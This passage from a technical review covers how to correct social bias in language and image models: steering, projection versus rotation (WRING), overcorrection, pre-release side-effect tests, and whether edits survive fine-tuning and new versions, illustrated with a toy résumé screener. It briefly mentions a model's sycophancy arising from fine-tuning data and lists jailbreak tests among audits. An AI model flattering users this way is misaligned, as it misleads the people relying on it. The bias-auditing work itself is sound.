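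| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

Adding the difference of means, the simplest kind of steering, had about a third of the effect of prompting and did far more damage to fluency. It did much more damage in other languages than in English, although its effect on the concept hardly changed. A developer who checks a correction only in English could easily miss the extra damage.

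The results don't transfer directly to bias correction, because they come from making a model bring an extra concept into every answer, not from stopping it from using one. Adding a concept this way probably makes some loss of relevance unavoidable. Both models are also small, and most of the steering took place at one layer. The average gives every side effect the same weight, whereas a hospital and a games company would weigh them differently.

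Prompts can also have serious side effects. Siddique and colleagues found that an instruction to be fair lowered Mistral 7B's MMLU score much more than steering did. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) reports that models asked to make a text harder to read also made it more formal, although the request did not mention formality. A prompt with few side effects may also leave the bias in place, as the anti-bias statements in Karvonen and Marks's hiring audit did. Still, the comparison by Yang, Jiang and colleagues is a good reason to try a prompt first, and to expect some damage from steering if the prompt fails.

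Their data also suggest that the side effects come from overlapping concepts. Weak steering sometimes improved a score unrelated to the target, and reversing the steering direction removed or reversed the improvement. General disruption would probably do harm in both directions.

### Predicting side effects before steering

If side effects come from overlapping concepts, developers might be able to predict them from the original model. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They first measured how steering towards one behaviour changed each of 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, taking the initiative and disclosing uncertainty. The steering directions were differences of means, and between 47 and 52 of them reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. For each of these, the models answered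 96 prompts at five steering strengths, and another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant side effect on another in 33% to 50% of pairs, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. These effects were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation.

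Developers often compare directions by their cosine to guess whether one edit will affect another behaviour. Even the best version of this measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects can be asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict both results. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that the angles between their bias directions poorly predicted the effects of steering.

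The forecasting method uses only answers from the unsteered model, between about 1,300 and 2,000 of them. The researchers train a linear probe *r* for each behaviour at a later layer. They also fit a matrix *W* that predicts the later layer's activation from the activation at the layer where steering takes place. For a steering direction *v*, the forecast is

predicted side effect = (*Wv*)·*r*.

*Wv* estimates the push at the later layer, and its product with *r* estimates the resulting change in the behaviour's score. A positive product means the score is expected to rise, and a negative one means it is expected to fall.

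Among the strongest tenth of predicted side effects, the forecasts had the right sign in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Forecasts of size were less useful. Ranking behaviours by how much they usually respond to steering identified the largest effects better than the forecasts did, although it requires data from earlier steering experiments.

These accuracy figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could read reliably. The scores also depend on a language model's judgement, and blind human ratings matched its ordering for only four of fifteen prominent behaviours. None of the seven groups of behaviours is specifically about social bias. For now, a forecast can help a developer decide what to test first, but its sign is wrong too often for it to replace a test.

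### Image classifiers that get worse after debiasing

Removing one shortcut can make an image classifier rely more on another. The UrbanCars benchmark tests for this with two shortcuts. Each of its two vehicle types usually appears against a certain background and next to a certain object, and the hardest test images reverse both pairings.

In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) applied several debiasing methods to activations from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in the same space. They trained a new linear classifier on each method's output. PRISM, PRISM-mini and RoboShot use a language model to predict likely shortcuts from the class names, then remove them with projections. The researchers also tested both versions of PRISM with correct descriptions of the shortcuts.

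| Features | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 81.2% | 38.7% |
| PRISM | 61.5% | 3.2% |
| PRISM with the real shortcuts | 67.9% | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini | 73.8% | 11.3% |
| PRISM-mini with the real shortcuts | 76.6% | 21.0% |
| RoboShot | 72.4% | 8.1% |

Random guessing would get about half of the pictures right, so an accuracy of 3.2% means the classifier followed the shortcuts almost every time. This was partly because the language model failed to guess the link between vehicle type and the second object. It could guess the link with the background from general knowledge, but the second object had been added to the UrbanCars pictures artificially.

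Even with correct descriptions, worst-group accuracy was well below that of the untouched features. Mertia and colleagues think this is probably because the directions for the two shortcuts overlap, with a cosine of 0.58. Removing one direction would leave √(1 − 0.58²), or about 81%, of the other's length, and the new classifier can use what remains. The fall in overall accuracy suggests that the projections also removed information about the vehicles.

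Training a new classifier on the edited features makes this problem worse. The researchers also classified pictures without training a classifier, by comparing each picture with a caption for each class. Worst-group accuracy was 0% without debiasing, and a method called FairerCLIP raised it to 58.1%. With a trained classifier, FairerCLIP's worst-group accuracy was 8.1%. Similarly, the profession classifier in the LEACE experiments regained much of its bias after refitting.

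Their own method looks for pairs of pictures from different classes whose activations are unusually close, so it does not need a description of the shortcuts. On UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs shared at least one shortcut, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method then learns a matrix that moves such pairs apart and brings dissimilar pictures of the same class together. Worst-group accuracy rose to 81.2% and overall accuracy to 90.6%. However, the method depends on some training pictures breaking the pattern. In the fully confounded version of Waterbirds, no landbird shares a background with a waterbird, so there would be no pairs from different classes with a shared shortcut to find.

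### Rotating instead of projecting

Projection can amplify other biases even when their directions don't overlap with the one it removes. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, explain why for systems like CLIP, which compare activations by the cosine of the angle between them. They define the bias of an activation *v* between two groups as

bias = cos(*v*, *c*₁) − cos(*v*, *c*₂),

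where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the groups' directions. A cosine divides by the length of *v*, and projection makes *v* shorter. If *Pv* is the part that projection removes, it multiplies every bias at right angles to that part by

‖*v*‖ / ‖*v* − *Pv*‖,

which is greater than 1 whenever there is something to remove. For biases that are not at right angles, a second term can add to this increase or offset it.

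Their alternative, WRING (weighted rotational debiasing), replaces the removed part with a neutral one of the same length:

*v*′ = *v* − *Pv* + ‖*Pv*‖*w*.

Here *w* is a unit vector in the space spanned by the groups' directions, at the same angle to each. Suppose an employer searches for résumés by cosine similarity, and an activation has components (0.6, 0, 0.8) along the directions for men, women and old age. Projection changes it to (0, 0, 0.8). This removes gender but strengthens the link with age, because the cosine with the old-age direction rises from 0.8 to 1. WRING changes the activation to (0.42, 0.42, 0.8), which is equally close to the directions for men and women and still has a cosine of 0.8 with the old-age direction.

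The researchers corrected one bias in image searches and measured the change in another, using three CLIP models and four sets of pictures (faces, celebrities, dogs and clothes). WRING changed the other bias much less than projection did, while still reducing the target bias. The measure counts both increases and decreases, so a larger change doesn't always mean that the other bias got worse.

They also corrected for gender in a task of predicting celebrities' hair colour. The table shows the accuracy gap between groups, in percentage points, for gender and for three attributes they did not correct for.

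| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 17.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Projection | 11.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| WRING | 9.2 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| FairerCLIP | 11.7 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 13.5 |

WRING reduced the gender gap the most and disturbed nose shape the least. But the skin-tone gap grew from 5.3 to 8.9 points, more than it did with projection. WRING's guarantee covers only directions at right angles to the corrected ones, and it applies to cosines, not to a classifier's accuracy. WRING reduces one cause of amplification, so a developer who uses it still has to test the other groups.

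Most language models rescale each activation before passing it to the next layer, so shortening an activation could have a similar effect in these models. Gerych and colleagues did not test this.

### Overcorrection

Overcorrection can reverse a bias. In the toy screener, subtracting *k* times the gender component from the weights (1, 0.5) leaves a gap of 2 × (1 − *k*) between the scores under a man's and a woman's name. With *k* = 1 the gap is zero, and with *k* = 1.5 the screener favours women by one point. Affine editing has no strength setting, but it also left Gemma-3 12B slightly favouring applicants from the mostly White colleges.

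A correction can remove a model's average bias and still leave it biased in every category. Suppose a screening model scores men 3 points higher than women for engineering jobs and 1 point higher for office jobs, and an edit shifts both gaps by 2 points towards women. If both kinds of job are equally common, the average gap is now zero, but men still lead by 1 point in engineering and women now lead by 1 point in office work. Developers therefore need to check the gap for each kind of job and each prompt they expect to use.

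Common bias scores can hide a reversal of the original bias. BiasFreeBench's score does this by counting anti-stereotypical answers as unbiased. Yang, Jiang and colleagues convert BBQ's signed bias scores to absolute values, which penalises a reversal larger than the original bias but would count a change from 10 points in favour of a group to 10 points against it as no change. Reporting a signed gap and naming the favoured group avoids both problems.

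### Attributes that sometimes matter

Some attributes, such as a patient's sex, should affect some decisions but not others. The World Health Organization's usual haemoglobin cut-offs for anaemia are 13 grams per decilitre for men and 12 for women who aren't pregnant, so a reading of 12.5 indicates anaemia in a man but not in a non-pregnant woman. A diagnostic model without information about sex would have to give two such patients the same diagnosis, which would be wrong for one of them. But the model should not treat a woman's chest pain as less serious than a man's when the evidence is equally worrying.

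Erasing sex from the activations would stop the model from using it to assess either urgency or anaemia. A better correction would target the model's reliance on sex in a particular decision, for example by changing the readout for urgency but not the one for anaemia. A penalty that depends on the circumstances, like the one in Fel and colleagues' golf-ball experiment, might also work, but a medical model would need separate evidence for each diagnosis.

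A language model also has to use the concept of race to answer questions about racial discrimination, and perhaps to detect that it is about to repeat a stereotype. Removing the concept everywhere could therefore make some biased answers more likely.

Experts may also disagree about whether an attribute is relevant, or change their minds. Doctors in the United States long used a formula for kidney function that included race. In 2021, a task force of kidney specialists recommended a version that omits race but still uses age and sex. A developer can't settle such a question by examining activations. Someone who knows the task has to specify which uses of an attribute are legitimate before anyone can test whether a correction has preserved them.

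### Tests to run before release

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes an edit's efficacy (whether it changes its target) from its specificity (whether it changes only its target). Most of the tests below concern specificity. Developers should run each test on both the original and the corrected model, with the same inputs.

| Test | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Signed name-swap gaps for each kind of job and prompt, at several strengths | Remaining bias, or overcorrection that an average hides |
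| Accuracy on the task and the overall acceptance rate | A gap that closed because the model can no longer judge applicants |
| The same swaps for age, race, disability and combinations of attributes | Harm to groups that the correction did not target |
| Cases in which the attribute should change the answer | Loss of legitimate uses, such as sex in diagnosis |
| General knowledge, reasoning and fluency, in every language the model will serve | Loss of capability |
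| Jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous | Weaker safeguards, or needless refusals |
| Separate counts of biased, unbiased and irrelevant answers | A better bias score that comes from suppressing unrelated outputs |
| An open-ended comparison of answers before and after | Changes that nobody thought to test for |
| A random direction of the same size | Whether the damage comes from the concept or from any push that strong |

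Existing collections can supply some of the data needed to test for side effects. For example, *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) combines 17 datasets on seven aspects of safety, including bias, harmfulness and hallucination.

Running many tests produces false alarms. With 100 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant even if the correction had no side effects. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) automates the open-ended comparison and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are due to chance.

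Small samples can miss real harm. Each additional attribute needs its own résumé pairs, about 15,000 to measure a gap to within half a point, so checking five more would take about 75,000 pairs. A developer who can't run that many should report the largest gap the test could have missed for each group, rather than claim that the correction had no side effects.

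## Whether the correction lasts

A correction that passes every test before release can still fail later if the employer uses the screener on a new kind of document, someone fine-tunes the model for another task, or the developer replaces it with a new version. Each change needs its own test, because a correction can hold after one change and fail after another.

| Correction | New inputs | Later fine-tuning | New model version |
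|---|---|---|---|
| Editing activations while the model runs | The concept may follow a different direction | The edit still runs, but the activations it expects may have changed | The old direction may represent something else |
| Editing the weights | The concept may follow a different direction | Training can overwrite the edit or change the activations that reach it | The new weights may not contain the edit |
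| Training the model further | The model may not apply what it learned | Training can reverse the correction | The correction remains only if the new version descends from the corrected one |

### New inputs and contexts

Karvonen and Marks found that directions from short, artificial scenarios worked on realistic hiring prompts, but not every direction will generalise so well. Suppose the employer starts using the toy screener on cover letters. In the earlier layer, changing a woman's name to a man's moves a résumé's activation by (1.2, 1.6) on average, but it moves a cover letter's by (0, 2). With the original weights (1, 0.5), a man's name raises a cover letter's score by 1.0. Affine editing along the résumé direction leaves a difference of (−0.96, 0.72) between a cover letter with a man's name and the same letter with a woman's. The edit that made the screener fair on résumés therefore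 makes it favour women on cover letters, where a man's name now lowers the score by 0.6.

*Bias after Prompting* (2025), by researchers at Apple, tested whether a pretrained model's biases persist when a prompt adapts the model to a task. The correlation between biases before and after prompting was at least 0.94 for gender when the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. In question answering, it was at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion. No debiasing prompt reduced this carry-over consistently across models, tasks and groups.

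The researchers suggest that correcting the underlying model may keep the bias out of its later uses. This is plausible when the weights stay the same, but a correlation between biases doesn't prove that a correction would carry over.

### Measuring how much remains

A simple measure of durability is retention, the share of the original improvement that is left after a change to the model:

retention = (*g*₀ − *g*₂) / (*g*₀ − *g*₁).

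Here *g*₀ is the gap before the correction, *g*₁ is the gap just after it, and *g*₂ is the gap after the later change. If an edit cuts a gap of 8 points to 1, and fine-tuning brings it back to 4, retention is (8 − 4)/(8 − 1) = 4/7, or 57%. Retention of 0% means the whole gap has returned, and a negative value means the gap is now larger than before the correction. The gaps are signed, so a value well above 100% can mean the model now favours the other group.

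The result is less precise than it looks because it combines the errors of three audits. With 4,000 new pairs per audit, each gap has a margin of error of about 1 point, so retention could be from about 40% to 75%. With 1,000 pairs per audit, the range would be about 22% to 92%.

Retention also can't show why the gap changed. Suppose the developers give the uncorrected screener the same fine-tuning and its gap falls from 8 points to 4. The corrected and uncorrected models now have the same gap, so the correction no longer affects the gap, even though its retention is 57%. A proper test therefore needs the original model, the corrected model, and a fine-tuned copy of each.

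### Edited facts after fine-tuning

Most of the evidence on whether a correction survives later fine-tuning comes from knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. Because these edits change facts, the evidence applies to bias only by analogy.

*On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compares edited facts with facts the models had learned in pretraining. Wen and Zhang tested several editing methods on GPT-2 XL and three of them on Llama3-8B. Of these three, ROME makes a small, calculated change to one layer's weights, MALMEN trains a second network to compute changes to several layers, and the last fine-tunes one layer on the new fact. Each of the three made one edit at a time, using 50 facts per model, and every edit worked at first.

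The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on other data, from which they had removed text related to the edited facts. They trained Llama3-8B on 100,000 examples of instructions and answers.

| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Unedited facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN's edits were less durable under fine-tuning than the unedited facts, although both ended at around 80%. The edits fell from 100% to 81.5% during fine-tuning. The unedited facts had already fallen from 100% to about 80% during the editing itself, and fine-tuning barely affected them.

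An edit's initial success does not reliably predict how long it will last. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the model gave the edited answers an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the correct answers to unedited questions, yet fine-tuning damaged the edited facts more than the unedited ones. Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining presents a fact in many wordings and stores it across many layers, while an edit depends on a few layers or a single wording.

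When an edit fails, the model may give a third answer rather than return to its original one. In one test, the editing method ROME changed a model's answer about who developed Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. After two rounds of fine-tuning on web text, the model's most likely answer was Intel. If bias corrections fail in a similar way, they could leave a new pattern of unequal treatment that an audit limited to the original problem might miss.

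### How much the model and the training matter

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, ran a broader study of 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They edited models with MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts across several layers; AlphaEdit, which is designed to avoid disturbing other knowledge; and MEND, which uses a second network. They then fine-tuned the edited models on commonsense questions or on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They either trained all the weights or used LoRA or its variant DoRA.

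The table shows the average relative drop in the success rate of MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits, measured on one set of factual questions after fine-tuning on commonsense questions.

| Model | Parameters | Full fine-tuning | LoRA and DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 35.4% | 42–45% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 4.5% | 19–24% |
| Llama2 | 7 billion | 74.4% | 20–26% |
| Average | – | 38.1% | 29–30% |

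The researchers conclude that edits last better in larger models and that full fine-tuning does the most damage. Full fine-tuning was the most damaging on average, but only because of Llama2. On the other two models, it did less damage than the lighter methods. Size doesn't explain the differences well, since Llama2 is slightly larger than GPT-J but lost far more of its edits after full fine-tuning.

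Whether edits survived fine-tuning also depended on the editing method. After full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL, MEMIT's success rate was slightly higher than before, while AlphaEdit's fell by 65–81%. AlphaEdit limits side effects by storing edits in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues suggest that later training can change these directions freely because doing so barely affects the training loss. Limiting an edit's side effects in this way may therefore make the edit easier to erase.

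LoRA and DoRA freeze the original weights and add their changes on top, so an edit can stop working even though the weights that hold it haven't changed. To find out why, the researchers compared activations before and after each step. Fine-tuning moved the activations much farther than editing did, in a direction almost at right angles to the edit's. The edits that disappeared had moved activations less than the ones that lasted.

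Corrections applied while the model runs can also become outdated after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning turns the toy screener's gender direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1), affine editing along the old direction will leave the same kind of error as it did on cover letters. Even if the direction stays the same, the group averages may move. The edit would still close the gap between the groups, but it would move every activation to an old neutral value, which could damage other behaviour.

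### Freezing the edited layers

One way to protect an edit is to leave its layer out of later training. Wen and Zhang tested this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, after editing layer 1. They froze the early layers and trained only those after layer 10, 20, 30 or 40. The more layers they froze, the more edits remained, and when they trained only the layers after 40, the model kept edited and unedited facts equally well.

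Cheng, Youssef and colleagues got the opposite result on Llama2. They made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, all of which worked at first.

| Layers trained afterwards | Edits that still worked | Score on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.6% | 81.0 |
| Only the edited layers | 57.8% | 65.4 |
| Only the other layers | 60.3% | 72.5 |

The researchers think training fewer layers forces larger changes in each one, which disrupts edits spread across several layers. But the comparison between training fewer layers and training all of them may depend on the training settings. With 100 edits, training all layers left 98% working, whereas the study's main experiments with the same model and editing method left 48% to 66% working.

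The studies also froze different parts of the model. Wen and Zhang froze everything up to and including the edited layer, so that layer received the same activations as before. Training all the unedited layers changes the ones before the edit, so the edited layer receives different activations. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement. A developer who freezes the edited layer to protect the edit should freeze the earlier layers too.

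Wen and Zhang point out that freezing limits what the model can learn and slows training. It also becomes impossible once every layer has been edited. Karvonen and Marks applied their gender and race edits to every layer, so freezing a permanent version of them would leave nothing to train.

### Bias after later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on unrelated data can damage a factual edit, but it doesn't train the model to relearn the old fact. Fine-tuning can also reverse a bias correction, because the new data may contain the same bias. If the toy screener's new training labels come from past decisions that favoured men, ordinary training will move its weights back from (0.4, −0.3) towards (1, 0.5). A model can relearn a concept in another form even while a penalty is active, and ordinary training applies no penalty.

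Steed, Panda and colleagues ran the clearest direct test in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022). They removed gender directions from the word representations of RoBERTa, a small language model, then fine-tuned it to predict people's occupations from the biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset, with the pronouns deleted. Before fine-tuning, they measured bias by how strongly the model linked "he" and "she" to each occupation. After fine-tuning, they used the ratio of the true-positive rates for women and men.

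The projection reduced the first measure but hardly changed the second. After fine-tuning, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Even when the researchers multiplied the projection by 50, the gaps across occupations correlated at 0.96 with those in the uncorrected model.

They also trained a copy of RoBERTa that started from random weights, so it had no bias from pretraining. Its gaps correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model. The model evidently could learn most of the bias from the biographies alone, so removing gender directions beforehand could achieve little.

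Steed and colleagues also balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation in the training data, but the gaps stayed almost the same, perhaps because the biographies still described men and women differently. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, they deleted every mention of certain identity terms from the training data. The pretrained model still rated the single word "gay" as toxic, so some biases do come from pretraining and survive fine-tuning. A correction made before fine-tuning might help more with these biases.

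*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), another early study, was more encouraging. Xisen Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model with an objective that reduced bias. They then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it again without measures against bias. They report that the first stage can reduce bias in the final model across hate speech, toxicity, occupation and pronoun tasks. Steed and colleagues accept this result and think their own evidence tends to support it, because that evidence also suggests fine-tuning can partly overwrite the biases of pretraining.

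Both studies used small models with newly added classifiers, so they provide little evidence about current chatbots. It is hard to find comparable tests from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers correct a language model's bias, train the model further on an ordinary task, and measure the bias again. Until such tests are available, developers can't count on any particular amount of the correction lasting.

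### Corrections made by ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make a correction permanent either. In the Llama3-8B experiment, facts written by fine-tuning one layer were more durable than those written by ROME but less durable than those written by MALMEN. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison, but fine-tuning a single layer on one fact is much narrower than the training developers would use to correct a bias.

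Broader training is also reversible, as OpenAI's work on harmful fine-tunes showed. A correction learned from varied examples may well last longer than a small edit, as facts learned from many wordings do, but for bias this is still a guess. The behavior that the next dataset rewards may matter more than how developers made the correction, and reading that dataset may not reveal the danger, as OLMo 3's sycophancy showed.

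### Moving a correction to a new version

When a new version comes out, developers can try the old correction before making a new one. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested this with steering vectors for mathematical reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector for every layer of a model, then added the vectors to related models of the same size. They measured the share of the possible gain that each transfer achieved:

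share = (score with the borrowed vectors − score with none) / (score with its own vectors − score with none).

| Model | From base to instruct version | From instruct to base version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 28% |

The vectors transferred better from the base version to the instruct version than in the other direction. Across all 14 transfers, including those involving math versions of Qwen, the median share was about a third. One transfer, from the math version of Qwen2.5-7B to the instruct version, made the scores worse (−34%). The study did not test bias, so these figures only show that related models can differ enough to weaken or reverse a vector's effect.

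Moving a vector between separately pretrained models is much riskier, because the numbers in their activations have no common order. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that in models such as Llama and Qwen, one can reorder the numbers in an activation and flip the signs of some without changing the model's outputs, provided one adjusts the weights to match.

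Suppose a new version of the toy screener computes the same scores, but its activations change from (*a*, *b*) to (*b*, −*a*) and its weights change from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, −1) to match. The gender direction is now (0.8, −0.6), and the old gender direction, (0.6, 0.8), now represents experience with its sign reversed. Projecting out the old direction would delete the information about experience and leave the gender gap unchanged.

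In Sweeney's tests, models descended from the same base kept 96–100% of the numbers in their original places. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 were pretrained separately, and no complete matching between them worked on new data. Only small subsets of the numbers could be matched consistently. The source is a preprint by a single researcher at a company, but the basic symmetry follows from the structure of the models.

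Copying a vector directly requires a shared order, but even then the vector may not work. For example, Gupta and colleagues' directions for misleading cues mostly did not match between base and instruct versions, probably because the bias largely appeared during instruction training.

Corrections to stereotypes learned in pretraining may transfer better. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small set of added weights to make a base model less likely to produce stereotypes and more likely to produce their opposites. To avoid overcorrection, they swapped the stereotyped and opposite examples whenever the model's preference reversed. They then added the same weights to the instruct version. The table shows how often each instruct model preferred the stereotype on StereoSet, where 50% is ideal.

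| Instruct model | No correction | Trained directly | Weights from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.2% | 49.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 66.0% | 48.4% | 50.8% |

The borrowed weights removed most of the measured bias and had little effect on the models' other test scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers could debias a base model once, and that the models fine-tuned from it would be "essentially unbiased". Their experiment doesn't test this, because they added the correction after instruction training had finished, when that training could no longer undo it. But it does support keeping the correction as a separate set of weights and adding it again after each round of fine-tuning. A developer would also have to check the text the model writes, which StereoSet doesn't measure.

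### When to test again

The safest order is to finish other training before making the correction. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control what others do with them, so anyone who fine-tunes the model has to repeat the tests. The schedule below is for the screener, but most of it would suit other models.

| Change | What to test | What to recompute |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt, kind of job, document or language | Name swaps in the new setting | The direction, if a gap has appeared |
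| Update to the software that runs the model | Whether a fixed set of inputs still gives the corrected scores | Usually nothing; restore the edit if it is missing |
| Fine-tuning, including with LoRA | The full audit and side-effect tests, on fine-tuned copies with and without the correction | The direction, group averages and any detector |
| New version from the same base model | The full audit and side-effect tests, with no correction and with the old one | The direction, unless the old correction still passes |
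| New version with its own pretraining | The full audit before any correction | Everything |
| No known change | A smaller audit of recent applications, for example every three months | The direction, if a gap has appeared |

A separately pretrained version needs the audit before any correction because the bias may have changed direction, as the race gap did in most of the models that followed GPT-3.5-turbo. An old steering vector could then make the new bias worse, even if it still worked as designed.

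Developers can run routine checks of 1,000 pairs during fine-tuning and save the 15,000-pair pre-release audit for the finished model. A check of 1,000 pairs can reveal a gap that has returned to 4 points but not one that has grown from 1 point to 2.

They should also keep the matched résumés and the code that estimated the vector. The old vector may not work in a new model, but they can estimate another by running the same résumés through that model once.
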